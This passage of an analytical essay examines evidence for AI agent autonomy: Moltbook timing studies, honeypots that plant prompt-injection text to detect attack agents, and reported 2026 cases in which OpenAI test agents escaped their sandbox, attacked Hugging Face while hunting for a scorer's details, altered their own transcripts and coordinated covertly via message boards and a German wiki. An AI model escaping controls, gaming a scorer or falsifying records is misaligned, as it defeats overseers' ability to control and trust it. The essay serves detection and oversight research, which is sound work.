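The revised version keeps that claim and adds an opposite one. Between 3 and 6 February, 47.9% of active accounts were autonomous, up from 9.2% just before the shutdown, and Li explains that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people did. The two figures could both be correct, since one covers six hours and the other three days. The explanations contradict each other, because one says all agents needed a person to reconnect them and the other says some did not. Since opposite results are counted as support for the same labels,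 the test does not validate them.

Both figures could have a simpler cause. The shutdown itself leaves a long gap in the record of every account that posted before and after it. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, 20 times in all, with a single 44-hour interruption has a coefficient of about 1.5, so it counts as human-influenced although no human intervened. Even if it kept to its timer for the full fourteen days, with the same interruption, it would score slightly above 1.0. Li's method section describes removing gaps shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the outage.

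If the outage did stay in the data, accounts that returned quickly would look irregular largely because their posting records include the gap. A three-day window that starts after the restart contains no such gap, so its autonomous share would be much higher. The published shares fit this pattern, at 47.9% in the window after the restart, 39.3% for 7 to 10 February, and 15.3% for the whole period. Li attributes part of the difference to longer observation exposing irregular habits, which is also plausible. The analysis code is public, so someone could check whether the outage was left in.

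The dates also need checking, because they are inconsistent and the comparison depends on the first six hours after the restart. Li's method section says the site went down at 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returned at 13:25 on 3 February, almost 68 hours later. The introduction says it went down on 1 February, which would make the outage about 44 hours if the time of day is the same. Li also counts 101 comments from one group of accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been offline under either start date. Luo and colleagues likewise collected posts dated up to 2 February.

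The test still shows that the mix of content changed. In the first version, promotional posts rose from 20.1% before the shutdown to 28.0% after it. In the revision, anti-human posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06%. Li interprets such drops as a sign that people had been driving the content, and the revised rules count a story as human-seeded if its share of posts more than halved. But "my human" fell from 17.2% to 4.4%, a steeper drop than for consciousness or Crustafarianism, and Li attributes this to a disruption of the site's own suggestions. Fading public interest could also have caused all of these drops.

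If the reset did apply to every agent, each returning account also had someone able to renew its access. This suggests that an operator exists, but not that the operator steers the agent, because an owner could reconnect an agent and then ignore it for a month.

A fairer version of the test would label accounts using only their posts from before the shutdown, and then record which ones returned first.

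### Regular scripts and irregular agents

Even with clean data, a steady posting rhythm is weak evidence of autonomy. Li's method would classify a script on a timer as autonomous, along with an account whose operator writes a week of prompts in advance and schedules them. Li argues that a steady rhythm is hard to fake, but acknowledges among the limitations that operators could schedule prompts at regular intervals, which takes only a few lines of code.

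Agents that nobody is steering can also post irregularly. The heartbeat only gives an agent a chance to post, and choosing whether to do so is part of what makes it an agent. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts on a fraction *p* of wakings, at random. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *p*). This is 0.71 for an agent that posts on half its wakings and 0.87 for one that posts on a quarter of them, and both values are in the unclear range. The method recognises such an agent as autonomous only if the coefficient is below 0.5, which requires it to post on more than three quarters of its wakings.

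The same formula applies when posts are missing from the data. Li's revision contains 226,938 posts up to 10 February, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues put the site's total at about 717,541 when they collected their own data, which end on 8 February. If Li's data held a random third of each account's posts, a perfectly regular agent would score about 0.82. If whole accounts were missing instead, the remaining accounts' scores would not change. The two totals alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

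An agent that reacts to events will post as irregularly as the events occur. One that posts whenever a cryptocurrency moves by 10% may post five times in an afternoon and then not at all for three days. Li reduced this problem by leaving out comments, which often answer someone else, but posts can be reactions too.

| What lies behind the account | Typical timing | Li's label | Does a person steer during the run? |
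|---|---|---|---|
| Script on a timer | Even | Autonomous | No, and no model chooses the steps |
| Agent that posts at every heartbeat | Even | Autonomous | No |
| Agent that often decides not to post | Uneven | Unclear | No |
| Agent that reacts to outside events | Bursts | Human-influenced | No |
| Person prompting by hand | Bursts | Human-influenced | Yes |
| Person's prompts on a scheduler | Even | Autonomous | Yes, in advance |

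A study of the same platform by Zerhoudi and colleagues supports this caution. They sorted agents by outside signals such as a verified email address, a confirmed owner and the site's reputation score, and compared their behaviour. They measured burstiness, which in its usual form is −1 for perfectly even gaps and 0 for random ones. The best-validated agents averaged −0.02 and the least-validated −0.33, or roughly 0.95 and 0.50 on Li's measure. Li's cut-offs would therefore put the typical well-validated agent close to the human-influenced end and the typical poorly validated one at the edge of autonomous. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead describe the well-validated group as more spontaneous and more engaged. Their signals don't measure autonomy, so they can't prove Li wrong, but irregular timing could reflect either human influence or a more spontaneous agent.

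Timing is much better evidence of coordination between accounts. Li found four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the total in the first version. Almost all of those with a readable timestamp came on 5 February. On 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median interval between their comments was 12 seconds, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with unconnected accounts. Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script. However, Li reported in the revision that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which could mean several operators or a deliberately varied set of prompts. Mechanical precision counts as a sign of human manipulation here but as a sign of autonomy in the heartbeat analysis. The 12-second interval establishes that software was acting and that the accounts were linked, but not whether a language model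 chose where to comment.

Long and Huang (2026), in *Manufactured Authenticity*, cited Li's work as a reason for using temporal regularity as evidence in their study of 996,834 cryptocurrency tokens launched on the trading site Pump.fun. They made the narrower claim that regular timing is "automation-consistent", and said that their groupings describe how accounts behave and do not verify who or what runs them. That scope seems right for a site that both people and programs use.

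### What the writing adds

Readers often judge from the prose whether an agent wrote something by itself, but they disagree about what the prose shows. Astral Codex Ten accepted some replies to spam as genuine agent behaviour because they were bad and vague, and suspected a person behind one that was better targeted. Li also took the specific numbers and absurd humour of Crustafarianism's founding post, which advertised 63 remaining "Prophet seats", as signs that a person wrote it. Both judgements depend on assumptions about what agents can't write, which quickly become outdated.

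Li's systematic version had another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, rate every post. A post's human-influence score rose by up to 0.30 for reading like a completed task, 0.25 for promotion, 0.20 for a forced "as an AI" manner, 0.15 for unnatural expression and 0.10 for being generic. Li thereby assumed that promotion and stilted prose come from people. An agent with a standing instruction to advertise a coin would score high even if its owner had not looked at it for a week. Li did not check the ratings against a second rater.

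Shared wording can come from the platform rather than from the owner or the agent's own choice. Moltbook's instruction file included the suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today", and in the days before the shutdown 17.2% of posts contained "my human" phrasing. Someone who saw only the posts might have inferred a common culture or author. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 32.9% of posts repeated another post's title and body exactly, which suggests templates but does not show whether a person or a program supplied them.

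Personal style is also a weak sign that a human wrote a post. Luo and colleagues matched 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter/X accounts and compared them on 43 features of topic, values, emotional tone and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This was true even of agents whose owners had written no public description for them, and an agent similar to its owner in one respect tended to be similar in others. Luo and colleagues think that agents pick up these traits from everyday work on their owners' messages and files. An agent may therefore write about its owner's hobbies in a similar voice while the owner is asleep.

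An obvious rival explanation is that some owners were writing the posts. Luo and colleagues call such accounts "puppets". They couldn't observe the true boundary between puppets and agents left alone, so they used 18 proxies for automation to test one of their main results, that agents more like their owners are also more likely to reveal private information about them. The result held. This is a sensible way to check whether a conclusion depends on where the boundary is drawn, but it can't show how many puppets there were. If all the proxies miss the same kind of puppet, their agreement is also less reassuring than agreement among 18 independent proxies would be.

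Zerhoudi and colleagues searched posts for leaked information, such as credentials, locations or details of the operator's identity, and found it in 26.8% of them. They treat a leak as a possible trace of the operator's instructions but draw no conclusion from its absence. But Luo and colleagues' results suggest that agents also reveal such details in routine use, so a leak is better evidence of who the owner is than of whether the owner dictated the post.

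### Older bot detectors and the lack of known cases

Researchers had spent more than a decade looking for automated accounts on human social networks before Moltbook opened. According to Long and Huang, those researchers found that automated accounts often leave patterns in their timing, language and network of contacts, even when each message looks plausible. People were poor at spotting these accounts by eye, and the cues they relied on were easy to exploit.

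The automated detectors had a record of false positives. In *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer, a widely used tool for scoring Twitter accounts, for three months on English and German accounts already known to be bots or people. The scores were imprecise, particularly outside English, and varied over time, so the same account could fall on different sides of a threshold in different months. The researchers warned that studies relying on the tool would count many people as bots and many bots as people.

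Those error rates can't be assumed to hold for agents. The older detectors tried to tell a program from a person typing, whereas a detector on Moltbook has to tell an agent left alone from one that someone is prompting, and a language model writes the text in both cases. The older work does offer a method, testing a detector on accounts whose type is already known. Li, Zerhoudi and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues all lacked such accounts. The classifier that sorted visitors to an instrumented website had labels for the kind of visitor, but not for who was directing it.

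Li proposes controlled experiments as the next step. Researchers could register 50 agents, leave 25 alone, prompt the other 25 by hand at times of their choosing, and log every instruction. Comparing the logs with the timing labels would give the first direct estimates of the method's sensitivity and specificity. A trial of that size would reveal a badly flawed method, but its estimates would have wide margins of error. Even if none of the 25 prompted agents were labeled autonomous, the true rate of that error could be as high as about 11%.

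## Decoy systems and direct tests

A honeypot is a decoy system set up to attract and record intruders. It lets the monitor choose what a visitor sees and measure the response, whereas the researchers who studied Moltbook could only watch what accounts did. The hidden message that agents on Tencent's cloud answered was a similar test, but a honeypot can repeat such a test on every visitor and time each reply.

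The best-known example is the LLM (large language model) Agent Honeypot. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, put it online in late 2024 to find AI agents among the scripts and people who try to break into servers.

### Planted text and reply time

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a decoy that imitates a poorly protected server accepting logins over SSH, the standard way to control a distant computer with typed commands. Reworr and Volkov adapted Cowrie, an existing honeypot program, and planted instructions unrelated to breaking in. These appear in the login greeting, the output of common commands and some of the files. An ordinary attack script sends its next command regardless. A language model receives the instructions as part of the input from which it chooses its next step, so it may follow them.

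Before the launch, the researchers tried several styles of planted text on agents they had built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents were more willing to do a small extra task than to reveal their instructions. The honeypot therefore presents a small task first, and presents a question about instructions only if the visitor complies.

The second signal, response time, came from the same trials. The test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, even to planted text, while people needed several seconds to read, think and type. Speed alone can't separate an agent from a script, because most of the attack software that visited the live honeypot also replied in under 1.7 seconds. It is useful only in combination with the planted text, which scripts don't understand and people are slow to answer.

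Palisade labels a visitor a "potential" AI agent if it acts on the text, and a "confirmed" agent if it also replies quickly. Several kinds of visitor can receive each label.

| Visitor | Acts on the planted text? | Replies within about 1.7 seconds? | Palisade's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack script | No | Usually | None |
| Curious person typing by hand | Sometimes | No | Potential |
| Person copying commands from a chatbot | Sometimes | No | Potential |
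| Agent on a slow model | Often | No | Potential |
| Agent on a fast model, nobody watching | Often | Yes | Confirmed |
| Agent on a fast model, operator watching | Often | Yes | Confirmed |
| Agent that ignores the text | No | Either | None |

### Eight detections in eight million attempts

Palisade ran the honeypot on ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it domain names that sounded sensitive, and listed it in search engines that hackers use. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential agents, or roughly one per million attempts.

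A very good test could also produce eight detections if there were no agents at all. If the planted text wrongly flagged one non-agent in every million, its specificity would be 99.9999%, and it would still raise about eight false alarms. Nobody has measured the actual false alarm rate, so we can't tell how many of the eight detections were real.

| False alarm rate | False alarms expected in 8,130,731 attempts | What the eight detections would mean |
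|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 81 | Rate is too high, since only eight occurred |
| 1 in 1 million | 8.1 | All eight could be false |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.8 | About seven are probably real |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.08 | Almost certainly all are real |

The count by itself therefore rules out a high false alarm rate but can't distinguish between the last three rows. Showing directly that the rate is below one in ten million would require about 30 million visits from known non-agents with no false alarms.

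Reworr and Volkov instead assume that scripts can't answer questions that require understanding, and that people can't answer as quickly as a model. The first assumption is strong when the answer isn't on the screen. It is weaker when the visitor only has to copy a string from the screen, because some programs collect text and reuse it. A control server could check this by displaying a similar string, without any request to return it, and recording how often visitors send it back.

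The bigger worry is false alarms caused by people, and eight million is the wrong denominator for estimating their rate because probably few of those attempts were interactive. In *Ghost Without Shell*, Valeros, Sladić and Garcia (2026) ran eleven SSH honeypots for fifteen days and found that 99.23% of 177,622 logged-in sessions were non-interactive, meaning that the visitor sent commands without opening a session to type in. If the same share applied to Palisade's attempts, only about 63,000 would have been interactive. Eight false alarms would then require about one in 7,800 of those visitors to follow an odd request out of curiosity, which doesn't seem far-fetched. This is a rough figure, since the share comes from other servers and Palisade counted attempts rather than logged-in sessions.

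Reply time excludes people who follow the planted text, as it did in one of the two cases that Reworr and Volkov describe in detail. That visitor acted on the text but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person who happened to comply, though possibly a slow agent. The other visitor acted on the text with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal its instructions. That session is good evidence of an agent, because a person would struggle to read and answer that quickly and a script would be unlikely to answer sensibly.

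The 1.7-second figure comes from custom agents built on one model. Models that work through a problem before answering can take much longer, so the "confirmed" label probably misses many real agents. For the same reason, treating the slow detections as people would be a mistake.

### What a positive result shows

A visitor that passes both tests is very probably using a language model to read the server's output and choose at least some of the commands. Replies that typically take under two seconds also leave a person no time to approve each command.

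The result is much weaker evidence about the rest of the operation. A person may have picked the server and told the agent to break in, and may be watching its progress. Like other traffic records, the session record doesn't show whether an operator permitted the break-in or could still stop the agent.

A person who uses an AI assistant can also test positive. Someone might paste the server's output into a chatbot, which may suggest doing what the planted text asks, and then run the suggestion without thinking. Many tools worked this way when Palisade launched its honeypot. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) notes that AI programs for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) typically required the user to execute each step and paste back the result. This kind of use is a third explanation for Palisade's slow visitor. The session would count as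 a potential agent even though a person carried out every action, and only the reply time would keep it out of the confirmed group.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also planted decoy credentials containing characters that people and models read or copy differently, so the version that someone later tries to use can reveal whether a person or a model copied it. This method doesn't require the visitor to obey anything, but it has the same limit as the planted text, since a person may log in with a password that a chatbot extracted. The study's best-known result, a 100% success rate on 11 practice machines, measures how well its defences protected the machines, not how often they detected a language model.

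### Counts since the first report

By December 2025, the public dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones.

| | First three months or so | Total by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 8,130,731 | 16,629,593 |
| Potential agents | 8 | 14 |
| Potential agents per million interactions | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The 14 detections came from seven internet addresses. Three addresses accounted for ten of them, and two of those three are numerically so close that they probably belong to the same network. None of these ten detections passed the speed test. The three confirmed agents came from addresses in Hong Kong, Poland and Singapore that each appeared once. A few people, or a few slow agents, may have returned several times. The 14 detections probably came from fewer than 14 operators.

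The dashboard also shows no sign of growth. After the first report, it recorded about 8.5 million more interactions and six more potential agents, or 0.7 per million, compared with 1.0 per million before. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The lack of growth is still surprising, because attackers were clearly using agents by then. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, report that in September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using its agent Claude Code against about thirty organisations. Anthropic judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored. Agents carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the operation.

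Other honeypot reports since then mostly describe single cases. daily.dev's *Catching AI red teamers in the wild* summarises one in which a security researcher planted text in a decoy website and recorded 58 requests in 19 minutes from one exit node of Tor, an anonymity network. The researcher judged the visitor to be an AI agent because it switched between tools, picked fake credentials out of the page's code, sent requests in bursts and changed strategy partway through. These signs suggest an agent, but many people share a Tor exit node, so the tools may have changed because a different visitor arrived. A skilled person with a few scripts might also produce the same pattern, and a single session can't show how often that happens.

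Headlines can also mislead anyone collecting such figures. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026) reports 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on honeypots posing as AI servers. The sessions were attacks on AI systems, and the figure is not evidence of whether an AI agent was attacking.

### Newer models recognise planted text

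A flat count of detections might mean that few agents visited, or that the test had become worse at catching them. Suppose ten agents visit in one period and the test catches 80% of them, giving eight detections. If twenty visit in the next period and the test catches only 30%, the count falls to six even though twice as many agents visited.

There is some evidence for this kind of decline. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how to identify the model and surrounding software behind an attack. In one experiment, five recent models attacked a decoy containing a published form of planted text, the same general type that had worked best on Palisade's GPT-4o agents. The text asked each agent to report which model it was. In 30 runs, none gave its true name. In the runs that the researchers could analyse for this, every agent described the text as an attempt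 to manipulate it, and 12 of 21 went on to call the server a honeypot or trap because of it.

The text may still have worked as a detector. Agents sent something to the address named in the text 27 times, but the messages were blank, contained a placeholder, or repeated a false name that the text had supplied. These messages did not reveal which model was attacking, but even a placeholder is evidence that something is reading the text, provided that ordinary scanning software wouldn't also contact the address. Palisade's test is meant to detect whether something is reading the text, so its sensitivity may have fallen much less than the zero out of 30 suggests. The agents also kept attacking after recognising the trap, and told their operator about it. An agent can therefore react to planted text while reporting to a person, which is one more reason not to read a positive result as a sign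 that nobody is in charge.

Pasquini and colleagues had more success when the attacker had to give the information to get something it wanted. Their decoy would not open a session until the visitor filled in a field stating which model it ran on, which looks like a routine technical requirement. This produced the true name in 14 of 15 runs in the comparison with planted text. In a larger evaluation with 15 models and three decoys, a simple rule for choosing among the names an agent gave picked the right model in 89% of runs. About a third of runs included at least one false name, often that of a retired model, which is consistent with the Tencent fleet's unreliable introductions.

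They also made visitors write short work documents, such as a log entry, before releasing any files, and compared the wording with samples from known models. This comparison alone identified the exact model 45% of the time on one decoy and 54% on another, compared with about 7% for guessing among 15 models. When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, the agents mostly did so, but the comparison still identified the right model in 77% of those runs.

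However, every visitor in these experiments was an AI agent, so the results measure how well the method tells one model from another, but not how often it would mistake a person or a script for a model. A person who asked a chatbot to write the log entry would presumably match that chatbot. The method is therefore most useful after other evidence has established that an agent is present.

The researchers have begun running these decoys on the open internet and report recording real attacks, including one they attribute to DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own agent software. Their tests included neither that model nor that software, so the identification presumably rests on what the visitor declared about itself. They call such findings sparse so far and give no total.

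### Agents that a decoy never sees

Some agents visit a decoy and leave before the test begins. *Honeyval* (2026) found that hacking agents recognised web honeypots that follow fixed rules more often than ones in which a language model writes the replies. Most of the agents also spent longer on the model-run honeypots. Palisade's decoy is based on Cowrie, which also normally gives fixed responses, but *Honeyval* tested websites rather than SSH servers. Pasquini and colleagues cite another experiment in which an attack agent identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases without special guidance.

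Valeros and colleagues' findings suggest a more mundane way for a honeypot to miss an agent. If a visitor sends each command over a separate connection, the honeypot has to link those connections before it can time a reply. An agent that works this way could pass the text test and still never be labeled "confirmed."

Most agents never visit a decoy. Palisade's servers attract attackers who scan the internet for weak logins. The group that Anthropic caught had chosen about thirty targets, and an attacker with a list of targets has no reason to try a random server. Decoys also miss agents that misbehave in other ways, such as the Tencent fleet, which was looking for information about zoo entrances and would have had no reason to break into an SSH server. The figure of one potential agent per million interactions therefore covers only one kind of intruder on ten addresses, and nobody can scale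 it up to the internet without knowing how agents choose their targets.

Honeypots also miss attacks in which the AI finished its work before the attacker connected. If a person has a chatbot write a break-in script and then runs it, no model reads the server's replies, so the test correctly detects no AI agent. Trends in these detections therefore don't measure trends in AI-assisted crime. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that AI assistance often leaves no visible trace in monitoring data, and that the company could demonstrate it in one case only because the attackers' development software was still on a device it could examine. Sophos concludes that the number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any vendor can prove. Sophos has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its reasoning is sound.

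Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that organisations already running honeypots start collecting data on agents, because researchers know very little about what agents' attacks look like. This would reduce selection bias by covering more kinds of service and more addresses. Operators could also measure their test's sensitivity by regularly sending agents built on current models to attack their decoys and recording how many the test catches. They would then notice if sensitivity fell from, say, 80% to 30%, and an analyst could correct the counts using the formula for imperfect tests in a later section. The false alarm rate would still be harder to measure, because that requires a large group of visitors known not to be agents.

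## Server logs and operators' own records

The people who launch an agent usually hold records that no honeypot can collect, and they rarely share them. Two incidents in 2026 are partial exceptions. In each, outsiders examined an operation without knowing whose it was, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its own. The outsiders' conclusions can therefore be compared with what better records showed.

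### What Hugging Face could tell from its log

In July 2026 an intruder spent a weekend moving through Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company used language models to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 logged events and to separate real damage from decoy activity. At first, commercial models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines.

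Hugging Face published four signs of autonomy: many thousands of actions, a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, control points that moved themselves around public services, and tools that resembled a framework for AI-driven security research. The number of actions suggests that software carried them out. The framework, and the intruder's progress through several unfamiliar systems, make it likely that a language model was choosing the steps. But the log would have looked much the same if someone had given the agents new targets every few hours. Hugging Face turned out to be right that nobody was directing the agents, but the signs it published did not establish that.

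Hugging Face did not know which model was involved or who was operating it. It considered two possibilities for the model, a jailbroken commercial one (tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both were wrong, because the main model responsible was an unreleased OpenAI model that nobody outside OpenAI could have listed as a candidate. Both explanations also assumed that an attacker had obtained a model and used it against Hugging Face, which reported the intrusion to the police. As with the classifiers in the Tencent case, the list of candidates may not include the right one, so it is safer to reserve some probability for "none of these".

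### What OpenAI added

On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, notified Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The company's agents had been taking ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. They got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and attacked systems unrelated to the test.

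The first accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face differed because each company described the part of the intrusion it could see best. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset that ran code on its servers. Someone comparing the accounts might have suspected two separate intrusions. OpenAI's later timeline includes both elements, with the agents finding exposed credentials on 10 July and beginning to exploit the way Hugging Face processed datasets on 11 July.

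Hugging Face also revised its own account. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, later corrections to the length of the campaign and the description of the datasets, and a correction on 30 July about which third parties were involved. A database entry made on 16 July and never updated would not identify the operator or the model, and would have several details wrong.

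SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent corroborated it, because a story about an escaped model also advertises the model's power. That is a fair warning about how OpenAI framed the event, but a less persuasive reason to doubt that OpenAI was the operator. The admission exposed the company to lawsuits and investigations, and the victim had already logged the attack independently.

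OpenAI held the records but did not immediately understand them. Its agents left their first note for one another on 12 May, and an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the agents' message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. When the agents' traffic brought down a shared service in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the service, which erased the board, but the agents had set up another by 8 July.

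OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the breach. The system did not cover these tests at the time. The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened.

### What outside investigators found in the records

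OpenAI then gave three outside investigators access: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

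OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 8 July and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found the message board and took part, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents came from several models, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased model. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it trained the unreleased model "to be highly persistent and diligent in its work".

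If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents used the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board after the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. So overall, an agent was unlikely to attack Hugging Face, but one active on the board by then was very likely to. Hugging Face could not have worked out either percentage from its log, because one agent can use many sandboxes and many agents can share one foothold.

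The records also changed the apparent motive. From Hugging Face's side, an intruder was collecting passwords and private data, which looks like theft or spying. Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program and bring back a piece of data as proof, but some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without breaking in. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that scorer, not for the answer key, as a simpler account repeated by SANS Internet Storm Center had it. Consistent with this, OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved.

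Agents' chains of thought provide the best evidence of whether a person was directing them. The messages alone could easily be mistaken for a human commander's orders, because they included deadlines, vetoes and instructions to hold. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation. The agents were directing one another. According to the investigators, one agent that coordinated much of the work sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

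Internal records can also be false. Agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and in tests they made one command appear in the record while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents whose reasoning they read wanted to fool the scorer, not people, and did not seem interested in disguising their chains of thought. Still, anyone who uses an operator's logs as the reference for testing outside methods should check them against a record the agents could not edit, such as Hugging Face's own log for actions that reached Hugging Face.

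The investigation had a narrow scope. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and their report covers 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI supplied the data, could remove non-public information and limited verbatim quotations from chains of thought to thirty. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators acknowledge considering that a harsh process might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

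In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on AI companies for future access. These objections matter most for anything missing from the data, and less for the published findings, which were embarrassing to OpenAI. OpenAI also supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the investigators complained of gaps.

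### Finding the operator from public records

When they started, investigators of the German wiki had no victim's report and no cooperation from an operator. No monitoring system had caught the activity (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*). Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found it in late August by searching the open web for signs of agents acting without permission. They published their findings with two colleagues on 4 September.

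DSEwiki is a 25-year-old German site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in a decade. In May 2026 agents began posting lists of links there, and from 16 June they used it as a message board, making about 13,000 edits in a week. They were answering timed rounds of research questions. After a long first round, they sometimes had only about a minute for each follow-up, and many had the same questions, so an answer posted by one could help another. The researchers believe the agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web and found a way round the restriction.

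The researchers could see only what the agents had written and which internet addresses had visited. They still concluded that the agents were running inside OpenAI. The table lists their evidence and what someone would need to fake it.

| Evidence | Why it points to OpenAI | What faking it would take |
|---|---|---|
| About 18,000 posts on DSEwiki and other sites | Fits a large internal test or training run | A program that posts a language model's output |
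| More than 3,700 self-chosen names, many mentioning OpenAI | Agents may know who runs them | A list of invented names |
| 98.5% of some 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure | OpenAI relies heavily on Azure's servers | Renting servers from Azure |
| ChatGPT's page-fetching tool read pages minutes after edits | OpenAI's models use this tool | Getting ChatGPT to open the pages, on a huge scale |
| Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI | Staff came to look | Access to OpenAI's network, or staff visiting for another reason |
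| Edits stopped a day after those visits began | Staff may have shut the agents down | Watching the wiki's public visitor log and stopping on cue |

The least plausible kind of staging is that people typed the posts themselves. Thirteen thousand edits in a week is one every 47 seconds, day and night, which would need a large team working in shifts. The posts also responded to events in ways a fixed script wouldn't. On 19 June, an agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that it would survive longer. The pace and the responses make it very likely that agents wrote the posts.

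It is harder to tell who ran the agents. A hoaxer could have launched real agents and told them to pose as OpenAI's, or an OpenAI customer could have been running OpenAI's models on rented Azure servers. The customer is the more serious rival explanation because it accounts for four of the six rows without assuming any deception.

The names add little evidence, for the same reasons that the Tencent fleet's introductions were unreliable. Each agent had apparently been told that it was running on a different date, and many put that date in their names, as in "OAIResearchMar26". This detail fits a real test and a hoaxer might not have thought of it, but it would be easy to invent. The number of agents may also differ from the 3,700 names, since one agent can use several names and two can choose the same one.

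The share of edits from Azure counts as one piece of evidence, because all 17,000 edits may reflect one operator's choice of where to rent servers. If OpenAI's agents would run on Azure nine times in ten and another operator's one time in five, the likelihood ratio favoring OpenAI is 4.5, whether the wiki received 17 edits or 17,000. Against a hoaxer who picked Azure on purpose, the ratio is about 1.

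Requests from the fetching tool are harder to fake. OpenAI publishes the tool's IP addresses, and a visitor who forged one would never receive the page, because the server sends its reply to the real address. The researchers counted 380,901 such requests in June, about one every seven seconds. Someone outside OpenAI could cause them by having ChatGPT open the pages, but a hoaxer would be paying for a lot of traffic that almost nobody would notice. A customer's agents might also cause them unintentionally, so the fetches show that OpenAI's technology was reading the pages, but not who launched it.

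The apparent staff visits are the best evidence against the customer explanation. On 21 June, thirteen new addresses that a public registry lists under OpenAI's name, associated with its San Francisco headquarters, began to visit and browsed the way people do. The agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days and stopped on 22 June. The visits alone could have come from curious employees who had heard of a site full of posts signed with their employer's name. But if the stopping date were unrelated to the visits and equally likely to be any of 30 days, the chance of it falling on the day after they began would be about 3%.

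That calculation is rough. The surge of posts on 16 June could have both attracted the staff's attention and brought the run closer to its end, for example by using up its budget. A few more edits appeared on 1 and 2 July, so whatever happened on 22 June did not end the activity for good. The researchers had other reasons to reject the customer explanation: six weeks of such activity would be expensive for an outsider, they couldn't find the questions in any public test, and OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked some of what the agents tried. The last reason is the weakest because it assumes that those safeguards work well.

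### OpenAI's response to the wiki findings

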